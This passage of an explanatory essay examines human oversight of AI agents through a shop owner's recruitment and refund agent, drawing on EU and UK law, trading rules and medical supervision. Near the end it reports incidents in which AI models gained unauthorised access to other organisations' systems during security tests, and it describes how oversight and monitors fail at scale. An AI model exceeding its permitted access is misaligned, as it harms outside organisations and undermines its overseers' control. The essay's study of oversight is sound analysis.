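She must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. She also needs a way to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. If an agent stops after sending 31 of 60 rejections without recording which applicants it has written to, it has halted, but the owner can't tell from its records who still needs a rejection.

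Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, for example, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls this obligation absolute, which is slightly too strong, because EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

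### Logs and the deployer's duties

Later review depends on records, and the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, they must also record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

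For other systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of what the overseer did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone exercised oversight. It is debatable whether the law already requires a record of the overseer's actions, but one would be useful. If a rejected applicant complains, a log that records only "email sent" won't let the owner show when the agent presented the rejection for her approval, what she decided and why.

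The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a deployer must do. The owner would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. She would have to monitor the agent and keep any logs she controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If she had reason to think the agent posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, she would have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. She would also have to tell applicants she was using it.

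Deployers may organise their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures, so they have some freedom to decide who checks and when, unless the provider's instructions specify this. If the instructions require a person to approve each rejection, reading the rejections the next evening breaches Article 26, even if Article 14 would permit it.

### Three ways to oversee the rejections

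| Article 14 | Live watching | Review before release | Retrospective review alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight while the system is in use | Yes | Probably, since each rejection waits for her | Only on a broad reading of "in use" |
| Monitoring for malfunctions | Yes, if she pays attention | Yes for the rejections, less so for steps along the way | Yes, but after applicants have heard |
| Overriding or reversing the output | She can correct it before it goes out | She can correct it before it goes out | She can reverse it if the job is still open |
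| Stopping the system | Yes, if the control works in time | Only with a separate stop control | Only with a separate stop control |
| Two-person check of a biometric match | Only if both confirm before anyone acts | Yes, if both confirm separately | No |

There is a respectable argument for retrospective review. "Reverse" would add little to "override" if every check had to happen before the output took effect. The overseer's powers apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a small risk may not justify stopping every action for approval. Legislators explicitly banned acting before people have checked only in the biometric rule, which also supports allowing later review elsewhere. "In use" could also mean the weeks during which the shop uses the agent for recruitment, in which case an owner who reads its decisions every evening is overseeing it throughout.

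The wording also supports the opposite view, that later review is not enough. A stop button is no use once a run has ended, and nobody can decide against using the agent for an applicant it has already rejected. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks, but a reviewer who finds a discriminatory rejection the next day can only try to repair it. The provider must also enable people to monitor the system's "operation", which suggests more than reading its results. On this view, an overseer needs several powers, and being able to "reverse" an output doesn't make up for lacking the others.

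Both arguments can confuse how the system is designed with how people use it. Article 14 requires a provider to supply a working stop control where appropriate, but it doesn't expressly require a person to be at that control at all times. A provider that supplies a good stop control and a deployer that mostly reviews the system's work later might both meet their duties if the risk is low and the instructions allow later review.

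*AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches a similar position, starting from the provider's risk assessment. If an action can't be undone and that leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, later review alone is not enough, and somebody must be able to intervene in real time. Article 14 doesn't require prior approval if the remaining risk is acceptable without it.

This reading is sensible, and it treats booking interviews differently from rejecting applicants. The owner can move a badly timed interview after the agent has booked it. But she may not be able to undo a mistaken rejection, because the applicant may accept another job the next morning, or she may fill the post before she notices the mistake. Reviewing rejections only afterward therefore looks weak. Reviewing them before the agent sends them fits the text much better, as long as the owner can also stop the agent.

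*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends pausing only the steps that depend on the decision awaiting review. The owner would need three hours to read the 60 held rejections at three minutes each. Meanwhile, the agent could go on arranging times for the 20 applicants it hasn't rejected.

No court or regulator has settled whether later review alone can satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, whether "in use" refers to each action or to the whole deployment, or whether checking a sample is enough. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that wants to rely on later review should write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and how it would undo a mistake.

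### Decisions that no person took

Data-protection law already covers the rejections, so the owner can't wait until December 2027 to think about them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A refund for a mug wouldn't normally qualify, but the GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

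Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Adding a person who clicks "approve" doesn't necessarily avoid these restrictions. The EU's data-protection authorities, in guidelines from 2018, required human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The decision is the owner's if she reads the applications along with the agent's ranking and makes up her own mind, but probably not if she approves 60 rejections in two minutes.

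In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this kind of human involvement in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender turned someone down after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Here, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

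The judgment matters to anyone who buys an agent that ranks people. If an outside company scores the 80 applicants and the owner interviews only those above 70 without reading the rest, the score may count as the decision. It is uncertain how heavily a person must rely on a score before it counts as one. Counting how often the owner disagrees with the scores won't settle the question, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a good ranking most of the time.

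According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Spain's data-protection authority advises against letting an agent do three things together without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent could easily do all three, because it opens files from strangers, reads about their health or family, and sends rejections.

### Taking part in a decision and contesting it later

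Someone who takes part in a decision can change it before it affects anyone. The right to contest a decision helps only after the person affected has received it, and only if that person contests it.

Suppose the agent wrongly rejects eight of the 80 applicants. If the owner reads every rejection before it goes out and notices 80% of the mistakes, she prevents about six wrongful rejections. Now suppose the agent sends the rejections immediately and a quarter of the wrongly rejected applicants contest them. If she corrects 80% of those, she helps one or two applicants, provided the job is still open. These figures are invented, but few applicants are likely to complain, because they rarely know enough about the others to suspect a mistake.

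The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relies more heavily on the right to contest decisions. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision", so reviewing a decision the next day does not change its legal classification. But the Act permits many more such decisions than Article 22 does. The main limits now concern decisions that use particularly sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British shop could therefore let an agent reject applicants in some cases where an EU shop could not, but it would still need someone able to reconsider those rejections.

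California's rules on automated decisions are more exact about what the person must do. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Without that involvement, a business generally has to let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Offering an appeal doesn't make the original decision count as a human one. The rules cover decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare. They apply to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, which usually excludes small shops, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

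### What trading firms must do within five seconds

EU financial regulators faced a similar choice between live monitoring and later review, and required both. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, it sets time limits.

| Duty | When |
|---|---|
| Monitor all algorithmic trading | In real time, whenever the firm is sending orders |
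| Generate alerts about unexpected trading | Within five seconds of the event |
| Act on an alert | As soon as possible |
| Cancel orders that have not yet gone through | Immediately, in an emergency |
| Generate alerts from later surveillance for market manipulation | By the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process involves manual work |

The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must risk staff who are independent of that trader. The five-second limit applies only to the alert. The regulation sets no specific time limit for a person to understand the alert and respond, and Knight Capital lost most of its money while people were doing this. Knight was an American firm and these rules came later, but at its average rate of loss, it would have lost roughly $850,000 by the time a five-second alert arrived.

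Firms therefore also need automatic controls. The software must block orders outside set limits on price and size. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, the software must shut it down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Firms use later surveillance to find a different problem. A trader can manipulate a market through a series of orders that each look normal, so the firm must be able to replay and analyse its records. Discrimination in hiring can also be hidden in decisions that each look reasonable. Suppose 30 of the shop's applicants are over 50, and the agent rejects 27 of them and 33 of the 50 younger ones. Every rejection might come with a plausible reason, and the owner could approve all 60 without noticing that the agent had turned down 90% of the older group and 66% of the younger one. The gap may have an innocent explanation, but she would see the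 gap only by looking at all the decisions together.

She has good reason to read each rejection before the agent sends it, which can save an applicant from a mistaken one, and to compare the rejections afterward, which can reveal a pattern. If she compares them before releasing the whole batch, the comparison can still help the applicants in it.

### Green's objection

All these rules assume that the person checking can catch mistakes. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Green also argued that the policies therefore do harm, because they make a faulty system look acceptable and let the officials who adopted it blame the employee overseeing it. *AI Agents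 Under EU Law* reports a related warning from the legal scholar Melanie Fink, that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures that nobody in that role could realistically have prevented.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could review both the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead.

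Article 14 avoids part of this criticism because oversight is only one of several safeguards. A provider must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and can't make up for a badly built system by adding an overseer. Johann Laux's broader reply, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is to design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased or incompetent, for instance by making them justify their decisions, sharing decisions among several people and letting other bodies check them. This is more promising than relying on one conscientious employee, although experiments have found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

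Green's demand for evidence still holds despite these replies, and it applies to later review as much as to live watching. A company can satisfy an auditor with six months of logs that nobody competent has read, or with a record of prompts that someone watching live approved out of habit.

The owner can run a small version of Green's test before she relies on her own review of the agent's rejections. A friend could write ten applications from well-qualified people, attach a plausible but wrong rejection to each, and mix them in with rejections from an earlier vacancy. If she catches only three of the ten, she shouldn't let the agent propose rejections. Instead, she could have it pull out each applicant's experience and available hours, then decide for herself whom to interview.

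## How medical training decides when to loosen supervision

An owner who won't let her agent reject job applicants may still want it to issue small refunds without asking. Hospitals make similar decisions about every new resident, a doctor who has finished medical school and is training in a specialty by treating patients. Residents know a great deal on their first day but haven't yet shown what they can do. Over several years, their supervisors go from standing beside them to hearing about their work afterward, making the change separately for each task.

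### Three levels of supervision

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programmes in the US. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) defines three levels of supervision:

- **Direct supervision.** The supervising doctor is in the room during the key parts of the resident's work with a patient, or follows it live over a video link or similar.
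- **Indirect supervision.** The supervisor isn't watching or listening, but is immediately available to advise and can step in to supervise directly.
- **Oversight.** The supervisor reviews the resident's work and gives feedback after the patient has received care.

Direct supervision is a form of live supervision, and oversight, as ACGME uses the term, is review after the fact. Indirect supervision is like having an agent work alone but able to reach its owner at once. Even direct supervision covers only the key parts of the work, so a senior doctor doesn't have to be present for all of the paperwork.

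First-year residents must start under direct supervision. After that, the programme's director and teaching staff use specific criteria to decide how much responsibility each resident gets. They must also consider the patient, so a resident who normally works alone may get closer supervision for a complicated, urgent or risky case, even if the resident has done nothing wrong. Programmes must also set guidelines for when residents have to contact a supervisor, so that residents don't rely only on their own sense of when they need help.

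### Trusting someone with one task

Since 2005, many medical schools and hospitals have organised decisions about loosening supervision around "entrustable professional activities". *AMEE Guide No. 99*, a guide to planning medical training, describes such an activity as a unit of professional work that supervisors can entrust to someone competent enough. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education in Utrecht, gives the examples of performing a lumbar puncture on a child and chairing a meeting with a patient's family. Each needs several abilities at once, such as technical skill and communication.

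Entrustment is a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do such a task with a stated degree of supervision. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* sets out the five-level scale that programmes most often use. The last column here gives the closest equivalent for an AI agent.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Closest arrangement for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, but not do the task | Read-only access |
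| 2 | Do it with a supervisor actively supervising | Live supervision |
| 3 | Do it with a supervisor quickly available on request | Working alone, but asking when unsure |
| 4 | Do it with a supervisor at a distance or reviewing afterward | Retrospective review |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | Checking another agent's work |

In a lumbar puncture, a doctor passes a needle between two bones in the lower back to draw off fluid for testing. At level 1, a resident watches a colleague do it. At level 2, he does the procedure while a supervisor beside him corrects the angle of the needle before it goes in. At level 3, he works alone while the supervisor stays down the corridor, ready to help if a child won't keep still. At level 4, he does the procedure at night and the supervisor hears about it in the morning. At level 5, he supervises a newer resident doing it.

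The scale has no clear place for review before release, because a supervisor can't check a lumbar puncture before it is done to the patient. An agent's owner can often check the agent's work before releasing it.

Residents reach these levels at different times for different tasks. In Taiwan, ear, nose and throat specialists train for four and a half years. Their national society expects them to handle airway problems at level 2 in the first year, level 3 in the second and third, level 4 in the fourth and level 5 in the last. In facial plastic surgery, it expects only level 3 in the fourth year and level 4 by the end. Experts agreed on this timetable through discussion and a pilot, and didn't base it on patient outcomes.

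The shop owner can likewise trust her agent with replies about parcels long before she trusts it with the website. She could also write a description of each task that includes its limits, what could go wrong, and a date when the agent's permission expires, as *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* does for trainees.

### A decision for today and a standing decision

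Supervisors make some of these decisions on the spot. A doctor might let a resident do tonight's lumbar puncture because the resident seems ready, the child is calm and the test is urgent. *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* describes this as an ad hoc decision, which covers one task at one time and sets no precedent. In a summative decision, a committee permits a resident to do the task from then on with a stated level of supervision or none. The committee uses evidence gathered over time from several sources. Formal assessment in North America uses only ad hoc decisions, while summative ones are becoming the main focus in the Netherlands.

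When the shop owner answers an approval prompt, she makes an ad hoc decision about one refund. A rule that lets the agent issue every refund under $50 is a standing decision, and she should have much better evidence before making it. She may be tempted to write the rule on a busy afternoon because the prompts are annoying. Experienced users of coding agents turn on full auto-approval more often than beginners do, but a user's experience doesn't show that the agent is reliable at a particular task.

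### What supervisors judge, and how well

Ten Cate wants supervisors to consider four things about a trainee: skill, integrity (including honesty and good intentions), reliability (careful and predictable work), and humility (knowing one's limits and asking for help).

Humility matters most at level 3, where the supervisor may not look at a case unless the resident calls. At that level, a skilled resident who never calls could be more dangerous than a less skilled one who does call.

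These judgments can be unreliable. *It does not have to be either or!* reports that in everyday practice, supervisors usually entrust a task without first observing the trainee in a thorough, structured way. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* adds that supervisors may have different gut feelings about trainees in similar situations.

In *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 residents by 448 supervisors in the Taiwanese programmes. Lasting differences between residents accounted for only 27% of the variation in ratings. Another 11% came from some supervisors being stricter or more lenient overall than their colleagues, and 10% from particular supervisors rating particular residents unusually high or low. The largest share, 40%, came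 from differences between occasions whose causes the analysis couldn't separate, such as the patient's condition, the resident's form that day or a supervisor's inconsistency.

One rating is therefore a poor basis for a standing decision. Chen and colleagues estimated the dependability of sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ratings reflect only differences between residents. Ten ratings spread across supervisors, tasks and settings would score 0.65, 20 ratings from five supervisors would score 0.76, and 30 from six supervisors would score 0.80.

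If one supervisor gave all the ratings, her leanings would never average out. By these figures, the score couldn't rise above 27 / (27 + 11 + 10), or about 0.56, however many ratings she gave. The shop owner is in this position if she alone judges her agent. Once she has reviewed a few dozen refunds, she may well learn more by asking somebody else to review 20 than by reviewing another 20 herself.

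The analysis shows that some supervisors are more lenient than others. It can't show whether supervisors are too lenient as a group, because it had no independent measure of how well the residents worked.

Supervisors also have to predict how much supervision a trainee will need next time. *EPA based assessment* reports that clinical teachers found this different from describing what they had seen, and that they didn't always understand the instructions. An owner who has watched an agent issue 50 correct refunds of $20 makes a similar prediction if she lets it issue refunds of $200.

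### Trials of closer supervision

Finn and colleagues (2018) tested whether closer supervision reduces medical errors on the general wards of a large teaching hospital. In the nine-month trial, 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients, each worked under two arrangements in random order. They either joined the residents' work rounds, where the team discusses patients already in the hospital, or stayed away from those rounds but remained available.

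The trial covered 1,259 patients. The error rate was 91.1 per 1,000 patient-days when attending physicians joined the rounds and 107.6 when they didn't. The rate was 15% lower with closer supervision, but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21), so the trial didn't show a benefit, though a useful one is still possible.

Closer supervision changed how the trainees took part. Interns, the most junior doctors on the team, spoke for 55 minutes when an attending physician joined, compared with 64 otherwise. With an attending physician present, 72% of interns felt autonomous, compared with 91% without one. Among the more senior residents, the figures were 58% and 97%. The attending physicians rated the quality of care higher when they took part, although errors had not clearly fallen. An owner who watches her AI agent closely may likewise overestimate how much she is helping.

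Ciarkowski, who summarised the trial for The Hospitalist, cautioned that it took place at a single centre that emphasises residents' autonomy. Results could differ where residents are less used to working alone.

Closer supervision at night also showed no benefit in a trial. In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) studied a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital for a year. They randomly chose the weeks in which an intensive care specialist stayed in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, residents ran the unit at night and could telephone the daytime specialists at home.

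Among 1,598 patients, 19% of those admitted in weeks with a night specialist died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the risk of death with a specialist present could plausibly have been from 10% lower to 28% higher. Patients stayed about as long under both arrangements, and Kerlin and colleagues found no significantly shorter stays for patients admitted at night, for the sickest patients, or in the months when residents were least experienced.

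Residents working without a specialist on site still had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a specialist or a senior trainee within an hour, in person or by telephone. The specialists at home and the senior trainees each received a median of two calls a night. The trial therefore compared having a specialist in the unit with having one on call, and provides little evidence about leaving residents entirely alone. Kerlin and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to hospitals with fewer or less well-trained residents.

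Other research supports closer supervision. A 2016 systematic review covered 32 studies of supervision and patient safety, 29 of them in medicine. Supervision of doctors was associated with a 24% lower risk of death, but results varied widely between studies and the reviewers rated this evidence low quality. They had more confidence in the results for hands-on procedures. Direct supervision of surgery was associated with a 32% lower risk of death, and direct supervision of other invasive procedures with a 67% lower risk of complications.

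An earlier review of 24 articles also found better results with more supervision. An independent appraisal, *The effect of clinical supervision on patient and residency education outcomes* (2013), advised caution because the studies were of limited quality and the reviewers might have missed others.

One likely reason these results differ is that some mistakes cause harm sooner than others. A misplaced cut does damage immediately, so only someone in the operating room can prevent it, while a doubtful treatment plan on a ward can often wait for a phone call. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it is consistent with their results. It suggests that closer supervision of an agent is most worthwhile for fast, irreversible actions.

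### What carries over to agents

Trusting a worker with one task at a time carries over well to AI agents, and so does judging whether the worker asks for help. An owner can test the latter by giving the agent 20 refund requests that lack a necessary fact, such as which item broke, and counting how often it asks. She should mix in 20 complete requests, because otherwise a useless agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score.

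Evidence about an agent is also easier to collect than evidence about a resident. The agent's tool calls leave a record. Its owner can run it on last year's refunds in a test copy of the shop's system without risking customers' money, whereas a resident can't treat the same 200 patients again to show improvement.

Honesty is a harder criterion to apply to AI agents. A supervisor can get to know a resident over several years, and ACGME expects every doctor to share responsibility for the care they give. An agent can't be held responsible for its work, so the owner has to judge its honesty by comparing its reports with the payment records.

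A more serious difference is that an agent can change overnight. Four months after releasing its Operator agent, OpenAI moved it to a newer model. A new tool or a reworded instruction can matter as much as a new model, because the owner's evidence was about the old combination of model, tools and instructions.

Some tasks are also too rare for an agent to build up a good record before it changes. By the sampling formula for finished work, 186 jobs without a problem are good evidence that fewer than 2% are bad, if the owner recognises 80% of the bad ones. At the numbers of jobs assumed for the shop's four-week month, collecting that many takes:

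| Task | Jobs a month | Time to collect 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $50 | 150 | 5 weeks |
| Refunds above $50 | 30 | 25 weeks |
| Website changes | 20 | 37 weeks |
| Stock orders | 4 | About three and a half years |

The agent could reasonably earn more freedom with small refunds. It is unlikely to earn it with stock orders through ordinary work, because they come up only once a week and its maker will almost certainly have changed the agent before it has handled enough of them. The owner can build a record faster by testing the agent on past orders, or keep supervising the weekly order.

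Copies of an agent also share faults. A resident who misunderstands a drug dose puts their own patients at risk, but a model that misreads discounts may cause the same problem on the same day in every shop that uses it. Six people watching six copies are in effect watching one trainee, which has the advantage that evidence about one copy applies to the others as long as they have the same tools and instructions.

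Success on one task may be a poor predictor of success on the next, though there is some evidence that improvement can spread. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes training an AI agent on simulated patient encounters. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were judging consistently rated the trained agent above the original model, and the gains carried over to specialties it hadn't trained on, such as oncology. But an agent can improve at a new task and still not be good enough to do it alone. The study also describes a substantial gap between simulation and real practice, so an owner should still test the agent on each new task.

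### Proposals for entrusting tasks to AI

Medical educators have already suggested using entrustment for AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, including ten Cate, consider AI tools that help with medical education, for instance by screening applications to medical school. They propose judging a tool's ability, integrity and benevolence for each task, and using an entrustment scale made for AI. Their framework is not evidence that decisions made with it turn out well.

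Two other proposals concern AI that helps treat patients. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) treats an agent's autonomy as a limited permission that people can withdraw. The software around the agent would decide whether each step is allowed and when a clinician must intervene. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests asking what evidence is enough for the next level of action, which errors are especially dangerous, and whether reviewers have too much to check.

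*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the AI company Pheo, gives the most exact rules. Their agent starts by observing. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, later produces outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally works alone under monitoring. It can be at a different stage for each skill.

To move up after the drafting stage, the agent needs a low correction rate, which is the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. The rate in the latest batch must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the system can reliably score quality, enough outputs must also pass that check. A person must then approve the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises above a second limit or if its work becomes too unfamiliar.

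Suppose the shop's agent proposes refunds in batches of 50, and the owner corrects six in the first batch, then five, three and one. Its correction rate falls from 12% to 2%. If the limit is 3%, the agent qualifies and she can decide whether to promote it. But the rule also requires improvement over earlier batches, so an agent that never needed a correction would never qualify. An owner who borrows the rule should drop that requirement once the rate is low enough.

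A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped looking, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting known mistakes from time to time. If the owner catches eight of 20 planted mistakes, or 40%, a correction rate of 2% suggests that about 5% of the refunds are wrong.

Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of an AI model's answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition. Another AI model judged the answers, and the average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after they added material about an expert's way of working. The pilot didn't test the promotion rules, and nobody seems to have tested whether an agent that earns autonomy in stages does less harm than one with fixed permissions.

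### Rules for the shop

The owner can still adopt the parts that make sense on other grounds. For small refunds, she might do the following:

1. Define the task narrowly, such as refunds of up to $50 for damaged items with an order number. Write down what could go wrong, and have the permission expire after three months.
2. Run the agent on at least 149 old refunds in a test copy, with the recorded outcomes hidden from it. She needs fewer than 186 here because she already knows the right answers and won't miss a mistake. Include the requests with missing facts.
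3. Approve each real refund for a few weeks. Decide on the right amount before looking at the agent's figure, and have a friend plant a few mistakes in the test copy.
4. If the results are good, let the agent issue these refunds alone. Keep the automated check and the daily spending limit, and review a random sample.
5. Bring back approval for unusual cases, such as a product the shop has just started selling, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.
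6. Return to approving every refund if the agent pays the wrong customer, or if three of the last 50 refunds she checked needed correction. Do the same when the model, a tool or the instructions change, and repeat the test on old cases before loosening supervision again.

Software can apply the sixth rule without waiting for the owner, but only she should be able to loosen supervision. If supervision tightens for one copy of the agent, she should tighten it for every copy that does the same job. She also needs to know when the model changes, so she should ask the seller whether it announces updates and whether she can stay on one version for a while.

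Three corrections in a batch of 50 is a reasonable limit for small refunds. If she notices every mistake, an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong will reach that limit by chance in about one batch in 70, while one that gets 10% wrong will reach it in 89% of batches. For product-safety replies, the limit should be one dangerous answer.

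## Whether oversight stays meaningful as agents grow more capable

The shop owner's rules for small refunds depend on her being able to recognise a wrong refund and reading enough refunds to notice if the agent gets worse. Both become harder when agents take on longer and more difficult jobs, or when many agents work at once. A person can then remain officially in charge of work she has almost no influence over.

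### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information about what the agent did, the understanding and time to judge it, and the authority to refuse or change the result. Her oversight also has to improve outcomes. Suppose an agent makes 20 serious mistakes a month when nobody checks it and 19 when an employee checks it full time. Even if the employee has an excellent screen and full power to intervene, her oversight prevents only one mistake in 20.

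More capable agents put each arrangement under strain in a different way.

| Arrangement | When runs get longer | When agents act faster | When there are more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Attention has to last longer | Harm happens before she can react | She can follow only one or two |
| Approval prompt | Each request is harder to place in the whole job | The agent waits, so she sets the pace | Requests pile up, or she clicks through them |
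| Automated check | A harmful series of harmless steps is harder to spot | It keeps up | It keeps up, but every agent shares its blind spots |
| Review before release | There is more to read, at her own pace | Little changes | The queue grows |
| Retrospective review | Early mistakes have spread further | More damage precedes each review | She reads a smaller share |

Among the arrangements that rely on a person, review before release holds up best because unreleased work harms nobody while it waits. But a long queue costs money, and somebody will eventually press reviewers to clear it quickly.

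Employees can also keep the authority to stop agents but become reluctant to use it. Rejecting one agent's draft delays one job, but an employee who halts 50 agents because something looks odd has to explain the lost day to a manager.

### More actions than anyone can read

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In early 2026, Anthropic cited a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. METR's latest measurements are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now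 finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If the length of the jobs agents can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. If the owner needs an hour to review a job that would have taken her ten, she needs four hours to review one that would have taken her a 40-hour week. A year later, at this rate, jobs would be ten times as long, and she would need a full week to review one.

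The trend is less regular than a doubling time suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with the companies' own data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models handled inside OpenAI, and 41 times Google's figure. The owner's reading load will still grow, but probably more slowly than METR's curve.

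The number of runs matters as much as their length. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review the flagged transcripts.

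The scan found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. But an earlier search, also run by AI, had missed one of the four. That incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Software made it possible to review far more than people could have read, but the review came too late to prevent the incidents.

People are already less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic's study of tool calls found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. Agents also increasingly direct other agents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a critic's list of complaints about the company,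 including that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. The list doesn't explain what "leads" means, so the figure doesn't show how much of that work people still check.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) suggests treating oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention instead of issuing commands. That describes the owner's position well. When she could read everything, she had to decide whether each refund was right. Once she can read only one in 50, choosing the right one to read may matter more than reading it well.

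### Work the overseer cannot judge

More time would help the owner check refunds, but not changes to her website's code, which she can't judge however long she has. As agents take on more work that people hand over because they can't do it themselves, people will be unable to judge more of what agents do.

Anthropic acknowledges that its findings come mostly from programming, where people can run the product, compare versions and review a change before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take the same expertise as doing it. For example, a small business might have an agent draft a lease because it can't afford a lawyer, which leaves it without one to check the draft.

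Agents are weaker at this kind of work too. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the research institute Epoch AI, six models attempted some of the institute's real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

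METR's staff could reject the designs because they design such tests for a living. A customer without that background would have received a tidy document and might well have used it.

The weakness comes partly from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check for success, and less well where success is vague or takes months to appear. Without such a check, an agent's advice is hard to review, and it is also hard to train an agent to give good advice.

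### Mistakes too rare to keep anyone alert

Better agents make fewer mistakes on familiar jobs, which is good for customers but makes the remaining mistakes harder for a reviewer to find. When 2% of jobs were bad, the owner had to read 186 for a 95% chance of finding one. At 0.2% she needs to read about 1,870, and at 0.02% about 18,700. Long before she had read that many, she would reasonably conclude that she was wasting her time, which is how automation complacency starts.

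That may do little harm while each mistake costs $10. But if she gives the agent bigger jobs because of its good record, one of its rare mistakes could be a $20,000 stock order.

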